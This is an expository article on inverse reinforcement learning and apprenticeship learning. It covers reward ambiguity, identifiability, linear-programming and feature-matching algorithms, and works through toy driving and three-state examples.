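# Apprenticeship learning and inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from expert behaviour

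## Learning a task by watching an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward that explains someone's behaviour. Apprenticeship learning is the problem of using a record of someone's behaviour to act about as well as they did, even if the reward is never identified. Both problems arise because people can often do a task well without being able to define good performance numerically. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes how researchers have used these methods to fly model helicopters, predict the routes of taxis and teach robots to walk among people without bumping into them.

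Driving is the standard example, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) used it to make their case in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A highway driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, avoids needless lane changes and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a numerical reward, so an engineer has to give each of these goals a weight. The weights determine, for example, how many extra lane changes one more metre of following distance is worth. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify such weights with any confidence. They granted that the reward may be easy to name in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but nobody can program a car with that. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour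 looks right, whereas people teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating.

### The decision problem and its vocabulary

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′|s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R(s) for being in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

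A toy example, with invented numbers, has all of these parts. A road has two lanes, and at every step the driver picks the lane for the next step. Each time the car enters or stays in the right lane, there is a one-in-ten chance that a slow car appears just ahead. The driver can then move to the left lane, which is always free, or stay in the right lane and hit the slow car. After a collision, the car continues in the right lane, with the same chance of meeting another slow car.

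| State | Reward | What the expert does next |
|---|---|---|
| Right lane, road clear | 1 | stays in the right lane |
| Right lane, slow car just ahead | 1 | pulls out to the left |
| Left lane | 0.5 | returns to the right lane |
| Collision | −10 | drives on in the right lane (no choice) |

The last column is a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Here every probability is 0 or 1. The return of a drive is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, or G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … With γ = 0.9, a five-step drive that goes clear, clear, slow car, left lane, clear has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.66, or about 3.73. The value of a policy in a state, V^π(s), is the average return from starting there and following the policy indefinitely. For the expert on a clear right lane, the value is 9.63, and no other policy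 on this road has a higher one.

A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions recorded from a demonstrator. An expert is a demonstrator whom the learner assumes to be optimal or close to it. For Abbeel and Ng's demonstrations, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. Recording ten samples a second gave 1,200 samples per style. The learner receives the demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function, written MDP\R.

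### Copying, explaining and performing

A learner in that position can aim at different things, and the names for them overlap in confusing ways.

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as its correct label. Any supervised learning method can then fit a policy to these pairs, without using a reward. An early success was ALVINN, a project at Carnegie Mellon University from the late 1980s. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe it as a small neural network that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and output one of a set of steering actions.

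Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains either an expert's policy or a set of the expert's recorded trajectories. The learner is also given MDP\R, a Markov decision process without its reward function.

Apprenticeship learning, in the sense of Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, seeks a policy whose expected return is at most a small ε below the expert's. Both returns are measured under the expert's reward R*, which the learner never sees. Abbeel and Ng also use the term for imitation of every kind, and Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, use it for any method that aims to learn the expert's policy, including behavioural cloning. The narrower sense is more useful, because performing as well as the expert can be very different from acting as the expert does.

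A learner can agree with the expert at most steps and still perform badly. On the toy road, suppose a copy of the expert has one wrong entry, which keeps it in the right lane when a slow car is just ahead. The expert meets a slow car in one step out of eleven, so the copy agrees with the record in the other ten, or 91 percent of the time. But its value on a clear right lane is 1.83, against the expert's 9.63, because it drives into every slow car it meets. Arora and Doshi object to comparing policies state by state because a single state may decide whether the task succeeds. Small copying errors can also carry the learner into states that the record does not contain, where further errors follow. A learner can also disagree with the expert without lowering its return. If the two lanes were worth the same, a learner that stayed in the left lane after overtaking would differ from the expert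 at nearly every later step and earn the same return.

A learner's performance depends on which policy is best under the reward it infers, rather than on how close that reward is to the expert's. Suppose a learner infers the right number for three of the four states but scores a collision as 1, like any other step in the right lane. The best policy under that reward never leaves the right lane, and drives into the slow cars exactly as the bad copy did. If the learner instead gets the lanes right but scores a collision as −1,000 rather than −10, its estimate for collisions is off by a factor of a hundred, yet the best policy is still the expert's. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a learner that only needs to perform well on this road can use any reward whose best policy is the expert's.

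Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses at a reward. They proved that its final policy performs close to the expert's, but they proved nothing about the guess. Their driving results hint that the policy can imitate the expert well even when the guessed reward is wrong. In one of the five driving styles, the demonstrator drove on the verge to the right of the road and came back onto the road only to hit cars. The learned policy imitated this well, spending about 73 percent of its time on the verge, compared with the demonstrator's 71 percent. Yet its reward weights rate the right lane slightly above the verge, at 0.0590 to 0.0564. This is weak evidence, because Abbeel and Ng print only six of the fifteen weights and the other nine might explain the oddity. They thought the weights generally made intuitive sense.

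Performance in the same experiment is hard to measure. The natural test of apprenticeship is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one under the true reward. Arora and Doshi call this difference the inverse learning error. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knew in the simulator because the demonstrations came from a human and not from a program with a specified reward. Abbeel and Ng therefore compared how often each driver collided or used each lane, and judged the style by eye. Exact performance figures come from artificial tasks in which the experimenter wrote the reward in advance.

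### From control theory to Russell's question

Control engineers had asked the inverse question forty years earlier. Kalaba and Bellman published *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* in 1963. A year later, Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) posed the problem in the form that later writers cite, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index corresponds to the reward. Kalman gave a complete analysis for a narrow class of systems, those with linear, time-invariant dynamics, a quadratic loss, a single control variable and a fully measurable state.

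Others soon applied the idea to people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, started from a complaint much like Abbeel and Ng's. Designers of automatic controls had to state a performance index but could not say what they really wanted, so they tried one index after another until the result looked good. The real criterion was therefore the designer's judgement. Obermayer and Muckler proposed to assume that a human operator is already optimal and to compute what the operator optimises. They applied the method to existing mathematical models of human operators. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea of an optimising operator. They also noted that a free enough choice of loss function makes any system "optimal", even an unstable one.

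Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the question into machine learning with a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Adams and colleagues, he asked what reward an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of the information reaching it, and a model of its environment. One of his motives was scientific, since a computational model of a human or an animal needs a reward, which can't be observed directly or easily invented. He offered no algorithm. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell (2000), gave the first ones and named two uses for them, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what a natural system optimises. An engineer who wants a helicopter to fly well can accept a wrong reward if it happens to produce good flying, but a biologist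 needs the correct reward because that is what the research is trying to discover.

Adams and colleagues think inverse optimal control and IRL have since more or less merged. Arora and Doshi still separate them and use "inverse optimal control" only for learning a map from states to actions, which is hard to reconcile with Kalman's own statement of the problem.

### Why want the reward at all?

If good performance does not require knowing the reward, the usual reason for inferring it is the claim that a reward defines a task more succinctly and robustly than a policy or a value function can, and transfers better to new settings. Abbeel and Ng describe this claim as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning.

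In large problems, the reward is plausibly a shorter description of the task than the policy. One of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a table of the policy has 16,384 entries, while the reward took 64 numbers, most of them zero. But the reward is that short only because the learner was told in advance which 64 regions might matter. On the toy road, the reward and the policy are about equally long.

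The case for transfer is stronger. If rain makes the toy road so slippery that pulling out at the last moment ends in a collision four times in five, the expert's dry-weather policy is worth only 3.39 on a clear right lane. A learner that has the reward can replan with the new transition probabilities. It moves to the left lane, stays there, and gets 5.50. With only the cloned policy, a learner cannot replan and needs new demonstrations in the wet.

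That argument assumes that the learner has the right reward. The learner whose reward set a collision at −1,000 drove perfectly in the dry, but suppose lighter rain makes the swerve fail one time in ten. The best policy under its reward is now to abandon the right lane, which has a true value of 5.50. The expert would drive as before, for a true value of 8.85. The dry-road demonstrations contain no collisions, so they could not have corrected the learner's collision penalty.

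The claim is a premise that experiments can test. Adams and colleagues report that Piot, Geist and Pietquin tested it in 2013, with mixed results. When the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, estimating the reward added error and made performance worse than direct imitation did. IRL clearly did better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed after training. The same group later found that IRL could also outperform direct imitation on complicated rewards if it had a good representation of the reward and the transitions.

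### What the basic problem takes for granted

In classical IRL as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner is given the full transition probabilities, which it needs to work out how the expert would act under a candidate reward. On the toy road, these include the one-in-ten chance that a slow car turns up. On a real highway, other drivers react to the car being driven, and someone has to estimate how.

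The learner also sees every state and action in the record without error, and the expert acts on the same state the learner sees. Russell's version was more careful because it treated the information that reaches the agent as a separate input. A driver who fails to pull out may be indifferent to collisions or may not have seen the slow car, and the learner cannot tell which from a record of positions and steering.

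Finally, these methods assume that the demonstrator pursues one fixed reward optimally or nearly so. Many also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has chosen in advance. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the features were the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, so the learner could not have represented the reward of a driver who cared about fuel. Abbeel and Ng required only that the expert be trying to optimise a reward, "without necessarily succeeding", because their guarantee compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible driver. The guarantee also holds when the expert drives badly. In one of their five driving styles, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policy spent a slightly larger share of its time in collisions than the demonstrator had.

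## Why behaviour does not determine a reward

Suppose the expert is optimal, and the learner knows the transition probabilities exactly and has the expert's whole policy instead of a few recordings. The learner still cannot work out the reward, because many different rewards make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by describing exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Later papers call these rewards the feasible reward set.

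### The condition a reward has to meet

Relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice is always a1. For each action a, let P_a be the table of transition probabilities, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. R is the list of rewards and V the list of the expert's values. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

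V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R

I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an expert who starts in state i. Multiplying this matrix by the vector of rewards gives the values.

A policy is optimal if the expert could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. The reward of the present state is the same whatever the expert does, so only the next states matter, and the test is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every state. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

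(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1

The middle factor turns rewards into long-run values, and the first factor compares the states the expert's action leads to with the states action a leads to. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) give the derivation step by step in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. They also point out that R = 0 always satisfies the condition, since the left side is then zero. So does any constant reward, because every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. Obermayer and Muckler's remark about loss functions was a version of the same point.

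On the toy road, the condition reduces to one line:

R(collision) ≤ R(left lane) ≤ 0.9 × R(right lane, clear) + 0.1 × R(right lane, slow car)

Even a perfect record of the expert's driving on dry roads establishes only two inequalities about the reward. A collision must be no better than the left lane, and the left lane must be no better than what the car can expect on entering the right lane. A collision reward of −10 or −1,000 satisfies both inequalities and so fits the expert's driving, but a reward of 1 does not.

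In an even smaller world with three states, A, B and C, the expert can move to any state in one step or stay put, and always goes to B. Each state's value is its own reward plus the value of being in B from then on. The second part is the same for every state, so it cancels, and the condition requires only that R(B) be at least as large as R(A) and R(C). Rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the behaviour, but so do 0.9, 1 and 0, or −50, 1 and 0.9. The behaviour therefore doesn't determine how far the rewards of A and C fall below B's, or which of the two is lower. A learner given any of these rewards still goes to B and does as well as the expert.

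If B is closed off, the learner should settle in A under the second set of rewards and in C under the third. If the second set is the true one and γ is 0.9, settling in A is worth 9 and settling in C is worth nothing. More demonstrations of the expert going to B would not help the learner choose between A and C.

### Picking one reward by linear programming

Ng and Russell added preferences about what a good reward looks like. Among the rewards that meet the condition, they look for one that maximises the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best action, summed over all states. They subtract a penalty from this sum, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, to favour rewards that are zero in most states. They also limit the size of each reward to R_max, because scaling up every reward would otherwise increase the gap without limit. The condition is a set of linear inequalities,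 so standard linear programming software can solve the problem.

The three-state world is small enough to solve by hand. With R_max = 1, the answer depends on λ as follows.

| Penalty λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a threshold, above which the useless zero reward is the best solution. They suggest searching for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. In all three rows, A and C are exactly equal because the objective treats them alike. The expert's behaviour gives no support for this equality.

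Two further algorithms handle larger problems. The first, for infinitely many states, treats the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features and checks the condition only at sampled states. Because there may be no weights that make the expert optimal, it penalises violations of the condition rather than forbidding them, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). The second algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it, the program starts with a random policy, picks the feature weights under which the expert most outperforms the policies found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. The Brown slides describe the algorithm in the original paper as "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

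Ng and Russell tested the programs on small problems, which Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code repository, later re-implemented:

- In a grid of 5 by 5 squares, an agent travels from the bottom left to the top right corner, and 30 percent of its moves go in a random direction. The re-implementation recovered a reward close to the true one. In the original experiment, according to The Gradient, only one square carried a reward, and raising λ made the estimate simpler.
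- In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to get to the top of a hill, at a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. The learner built its reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and the result had the structure of the true reward.
- A continuous version of the grid, learned from sampled trajectories, gave what Shaz-5 calls reasonable solutions.

These successes depend a good deal on the set-up. The sparsity penalty favours rewards like a single rewarded square, and a mountain-car learner that can only use position cannot propose a reward for speed. Zhu and colleagues ran the linear program on a 16-by-16 grid in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where a random reward would score about 0.

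They also found that if an expert pursues several goals in turn, its recorded actions can contradict each other when treated as a single policy, and the program is then likely to return R = 0. The same happens in the three-state world if the expert goes from A to B, B to C and C to A, since only a constant reward makes all three moves optimal. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues cut the record where the goal changes and infer a separate reward for each piece. In their example, they gave the program the cutting points.

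### How the fitting rewards differ

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists scale and potential shaping among the ways that rewards fitting the same behaviour can differ. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so the scale of the reward can't be inferred from the expert's choices. This causes no problem until someone wants to add another cost, such as the price of fuel, to the inferred reward and needs to know how many units of one are worth a unit of the other.

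Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the three-state world with γ = 0.9, let Φ(A) be 5 and the others 0. Moving from B to A then adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving A on the next step subtracts 5, which is 4.5 after discounting, and staying in A subtracts 0.5 at every step. Along any endless path, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for all policies. Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies of every MDP unchanged, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

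Shaping therefore remains harmless when the transitions change, provided the bonus is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches. But many methods store a reward for each state and action, r(s, a), in which the bonus is averaged over next states using the old transition probabilities. In a new environment those averages are wrong, so the bonuses no longer cancel and the learner pursues rewards that were never part of the task.

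States that the expert avoids are another source of ambiguity. On the toy road, the condition sets an upper limit on the collision reward but no lower limit. An optimal expert would have gone to a state that was attractive enough, so avoiding it shows that the state is not too good, but not how bad it is. If no action leads to a state, its reward can be any number.

An expert who is indifferent between two actions may always take the same one out of habit, and Ng and Russell's program will then look for a reward that makes that action strictly better. Conversely, a reward under which several actions tie can make the expert's policy optimal along with others that the expert would never follow. The extreme case is R = 0, which makes every policy optimal. Ties may also explain why, in the 16 by 16 grid of Zhu and colleagues, the optimal policy computed from the recovered reward matched the expert's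 in only 94 percent of the squares, even though their program requires the expert's policy to be optimal under that reward.

### When the ambiguity costs something

Any reward that fits the demonstrations is good enough in the environment where they were recorded, as long as it doesn't rate worse behaviour as highly as the expert's. Problems arise when the learner uses that reward in a different environment. In the light rain of the previous section, where one swerve in ten fails, and with the other rewards known, the driver should go on using the right lane if the collision reward is above about −55 and keep to the left if it is below. The demonstrations on the dry road are consistent with any collision reward up to 0.5, so they don't settle which plan is right. The learner that guessed −1,000 was merely too cautious, but the opposite mistake loses far more reward. If the collision reward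 is really −1,000 and the learner assumes −10, it keeps driving in the right lane for a return of about −65, when staying left would have returned 5.50.

Cao and colleagues connect this problem to a critique in economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so patterns fitted to past behaviour predict the effects of a new policy poorly. Predicting how people will respond requires knowing the rewards they actually face, not just a reward that reproduces their old behaviour.

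### What extra evidence can settle

An optimal expert gives away very little because it never takes the second-best action. An expert who sometimes does so reveals more. Cao and colleagues study an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises its reward plus λ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices, so that it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. They prove that the rewards that fit such a policy π are exactly those of the form

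r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is then the value function under that reward. The last two terms are potential shaping averaged over next states, with Φ = −v. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities add up to 1, and n unknowns are left over. The policy shows how much the expert wants to take each action, but not how much of that is due to the immediate reward and how much to the states that follow.

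Suppose that the three states have three buttons, each leading to one state, and that the expert presses B 80 percent of the time, A 15 percent and C 5 percent, whatever state it is in. It may like being in state B, or it may like pressing button B. Rewiring the buttons so that B leads to C would show which, because an expert who likes the state will change buttons. Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. If two experts have the same reward but act under different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the environments differ enough. The environments differ enough when a particular system of linear equations has only trivial solutions. In the three-state world, a second discount factor meets this condition even without rewiring. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the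 estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward. For experts who are simply optimal, Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and others showing that observing the expert in several well-chosen environments determines a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

The designer can also supply the missing information by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out a preference for a button itself, so in the three-state world the button-pressing frequencies determine the difference in reward between A and C. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, R(A) exceeds R(C) by log(15/5)/0.9, or 1.22, so the learner knows to go to A when B is closed. The assumption is not enough in every world. If all the actions lead to the same next states, the expert's choices contain no information about the rewards of those states. Cao and colleagues give conditions that distinguish the worlds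 where the assumption is enough from those where it is not.

An anchor action is one whose reward the designer knows in every state, such as waiting, with a reward of zero. Substituting the known rewards into the formula above gives one equation for each state, with v as the only unknown. These equations have exactly one solution, for the same reason that (I − γP_a1) always has an inverse, so they determine v and therefore every other reward, including the constant. If waiting is actually unpleasant, setting its reward to zero can distort the inferred reward of every other action.

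Deadlines also help identify the reward. An expert with one step left considers only the immediate reward and any final reward given when the task ends, so changes in its behaviour as the deadline approaches distinguish immediate from future rewards. A result of Cao and colleagues for deterministic environments implies that two steps are enough in the three-state world if the final reward is known. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, by Dvijotham and Todorov, instead considers only a class of decision problems in which the policy uniquely determines the cost and the value function.

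All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns rewards into choices. This includes knowing λ, since multiplying both the reward and λ by ten produces the same behaviour. If the expert has unknown biases, they add an ambiguity that observing the expert in more environments cannot remove.

### Choosing without extra evidence

Often the learner has only one environment and one record of the expert's behaviour. One response is to estimate something the data do determine instead of the true reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the rewards that fit the data, and gives guarantees for estimating it from limited data. That reward is well defined, but it need not be what the expert wants. The feasible-set approach keeps all the rewards that fit, so the learner can account for the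 uncertainty when it acts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this approach to imperfect demonstrators.

A learner with a set of possible rewards still needs a way to choose what to do in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods use any reward from the set, which may not be the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest shortfall over all rewards in the set. They require a limit on the rewards, since a collision on the toy road could otherwise be arbitrarily bad, and the computation is hard in general. Average-case methods minimise the expected shortfall under some weighting of the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli favour these as a compromise.

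A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the smallest average shortfall is the best policy for the average reward. That average depends on how probable each reward is assumed to be. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more probable than others before any expert behaviour is observed. They therefore put limits on the values and the advantages (how much worse an action is than the best one) instead of on the rewards, which makes every deterministic policy correspond to an equal volume of rewards.

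The average over the feasible set, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid, then has a simple form. For an optimal expert, after rescaling, it is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in each state the expert visits, and 1/A for every action in unvisited states, where A is the number of actions. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, it is log π(a|s), which is the formula of Cao and colleagues with v set to zero and the scale dropped. Under this reward, the immediate reward of each action explains all of the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that in the original environment any policy that is optimal for the centroid is optimal for the expert's true reward, provided that the model of the expert is correct, so it does not matter how ties are broken there. Estimating the centroid also takes few demonstrations. If an optimal expert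 visits ten states and reaches each of them in at least one trajectory out of five, their bound implies that 27 sufficiently long trajectories give the exact centroid with 95 percent probability.

A learner that plans with the centroid in a new environment tends to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a 10 by 10 grid where the new environment reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies resembled one built to mimic the expert's states and actions as closely as possible. Repeating the actions is right if the expert liked the actions themselves, but an expert who wanted to reach a particular place would have pressed the opposite arrows. The test compared the policies with the mimicking policy and did not measure how well they would serve either kind of expert.

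The state in which the recording starts can also change what the learner does. Suppose the three-state expert starts in A and goes to B, so the recording never shows it in C. With B closed off, the centroid gives 0 for staying in A and 1/3 for each step in C, so the learner moves to C. If the recording had started in C, the learner would have moved to A.

On the toy road, the centroid gives 1 for each of the expert's choices in the three states it visits and ½ for being in a collision. In the heavy rain of the previous section, where four in five swerves fail, the best plan for that reward is to drive exactly as the expert did in the dry, so the learner does no better than the cloned policy. That plan would have been right for a driver who thought a collision barely worse than the left lane, and the expert's driving in the dry is just as consistent with that driver.

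## Matching the expert's feature expectations

A learner that will act in the same environment as the expert does not need to know the true reward. Abbeel and Ng described each policy by a few totals, such as the time it spends in each lane and the number of collisions it causes, and looked for a policy whose totals match the expert's. Two policies with the same totals earn the same return under any reward that is a weighted sum of these quantities. If the expert's reward has this form, the learner performs as well as the expert without knowing the weights.

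### Value as a weighted total

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes a state, for example 1 if the car is in the right lane and 0 if it is not. The designer chooses k features, and φ(s) lists their values in state s. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w that the learner does not know:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum and the average in the expected return of a policy π:

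E[Σ γᵗR(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γᵗφ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The feature expectations of a policy π are a vector, μ(π), containing the expected discounted sum of each feature. They depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so a learner can compute them for any policy and estimate the expert's from the demonstrations.

On the toy road, take three features: being in the right lane, being in the left lane and being in a collision. The true weights are 1, 0.5 and −10. For drives that start on a clear right lane, with γ = 0.9, the expert and the bad copy that never pulls out have these feature expectations:

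| Policy | Right lane | Left lane | Collision | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9.257 | 0.743 | 0 | 9.63 |
| Copy that never pulls out | 9.257 | 0 | 0.743 | 1.83 |

The copy's feature expectations show its fault clearly. All the time that the expert spends in the left lane has turned into collisions.

Suppose a learner finds a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. For any weights w of length at most 1,

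|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is an application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1 and the length of w at most 1. The inequality holds for all such weights, including the true ones, so the learner never has to find the true weights. The inequality also limits how far the learner can exceed the expert. Later methods remove this limit by treating the problem as a game.

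The maximum difference in value is proportional to the length of the weight vector. The toy road's weights have length 10.06, and the bad copy's feature expectations are 1.05 away from the expert's, so their values can differ by at most 10.6. They actually differ by 7.80.

### Two ways to find a match

Checking every policy is impossible except in tiny problems. Abbeel and Ng's grid world, with four actions and 16,384 states, has 4 to the power 16,384 deterministic policies. Both of their algorithms instead run an ordinary reinforcement learning program repeatedly, with a different guess at the weights each time.

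The max-margin method works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add its feature expectations to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 produces a guess at the expert's reward, much as Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories does. The limit on the length of w makes this step a quadratic program rather than a linear one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points. Here, the expert is on one side and all the learner's policies are on the other.

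When the method stops, for every allowed reward at least one policy on the list scores at most ε below the expert, but it may be a different policy for each reward. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A person can examine the policies and pick a good one, and by a geometric theorem, they need to examine at most k + 1. Alternatively, the learner can find the weighted average of the listed policies' feature expectations closest to μ_E and use those weights as probabilities. At the start of each episode, it draws one policy with these probabilities and follows it to the end. This mixed policy has exactly the averaged feature expectations, so the inequality above applies to it.

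The projection method replaces the quadratic program with a short formula. It keeps a single point, μ̄, which is the average of the feature expectations found so far under some set of mixing probabilities. The next guess at the weights is simply w = μ_E − μ̄, the direction from that point to the expert. The learner computes the best policy for these weights, with feature expectations μ′, and moves μ̄ along the line towards μ′ until it is as close to μ_E as that line allows:

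μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), where α = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖²

A small example problem has two features and three policies, whose feature expectations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The expert's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.4), and the learner starts with the policy at (0, 0).

| Round | Current point μ̄ | Weights w | Distance to expert | Best policy for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | (1, 0) |
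| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.42, 0.29) | (0.18, 0.11) | 0.21 | (1, 0) |

In round 1, the first policy earns 0.6 under the guessed weights and the second earns 0.4, so the learner moves towards the first, at (1, 0), and stops at (0.6, 0), directly below the expert. The learner now differs from the expert only in the second feature, so round 2 produces the policy at (0, 1). The step size in round 2 is 0.4/1.36, or about 0.29.

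After round 2, the learner has all the policies it needs. Following the first policy in 60 percent of episodes and the second in 40 percent gives feature expectations of exactly (0.6, 0.4). The max-margin method would find this mixture in its third round and stop, because it searches every weighted average of the listed policies. The projection method searches only one line at a time, so it needs more rounds.

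Either policy alone can earn less than the expert. If only the second feature carries reward, so that w = (0, 1), the policy at (1, 0) earns nothing and the expert earns 0.4. If only the first feature does, the policy at (0, 1) earns nothing and the expert earns 0.6. The mixture earns 0.6w₁ + 0.4w₂, which equals the expert's return for any weights. Because the expert's return is a weighted average of the two pure policies' returns, at least one of them always does as well as the expert, but a learner that doesn't know w can't tell which.

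A mixed policy may look nothing like the expert in any single episode. If the two features were time in the left and right lanes, the expert might change lanes during every drive while the learner stayed in one lane for a whole drive and in the other for the next. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier theorem to turn any mixture into one policy that randomises at each step. In each state, the new policy chooses an action with a probability equal to that action's share of the mixture's discounted visits to the state, so its feature expectations are the same as the mixture's. Usually many policies match the expert equally well, and *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains how maximising the randomness of the actions selects one of them.

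### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both methods stop after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. The proof rests on how much a single projection gains. Measure positions from the current point μ̄, and let e be the position of the expert and m that of the new policy. The squared distance to the expert is ‖e‖² before the projection and ‖e‖² − (m·e)²/‖m‖² after it. The new policy is the best one for the weights e. The expert's own policy was one of the candidates, so m·e is at least ‖e‖², and the squared distance shrinks by a fraction of at least ‖e‖²/‖m‖².

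Every feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so ‖m‖ is at most √k/(1 − γ). As long as the distance exceeds ε, each round therefore removes at least a fraction (1 − γ)²ε²/k of the squared distance. The distance starts at √k/(1 − γ) or less, and shrinking it repeatedly at this rate gives the bound. The lemma printed in 2004 has k in place of √k at one point, which would put k² in the result. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, restate the proof with √k throughout. They also allow for a planner that returns slightly suboptimal policies. By their analysis, the planner's error can be up to ε², so matching to within 0.1 requires a planner accurate to 0.01.

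The logarithm appears because the proof treats every round as if it made as little progress as the final one. Zahavy and colleagues noticed that the projection method is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimising a convex function over a convex set. The standard analysis of that algorithm gives a bound without the logarithm.

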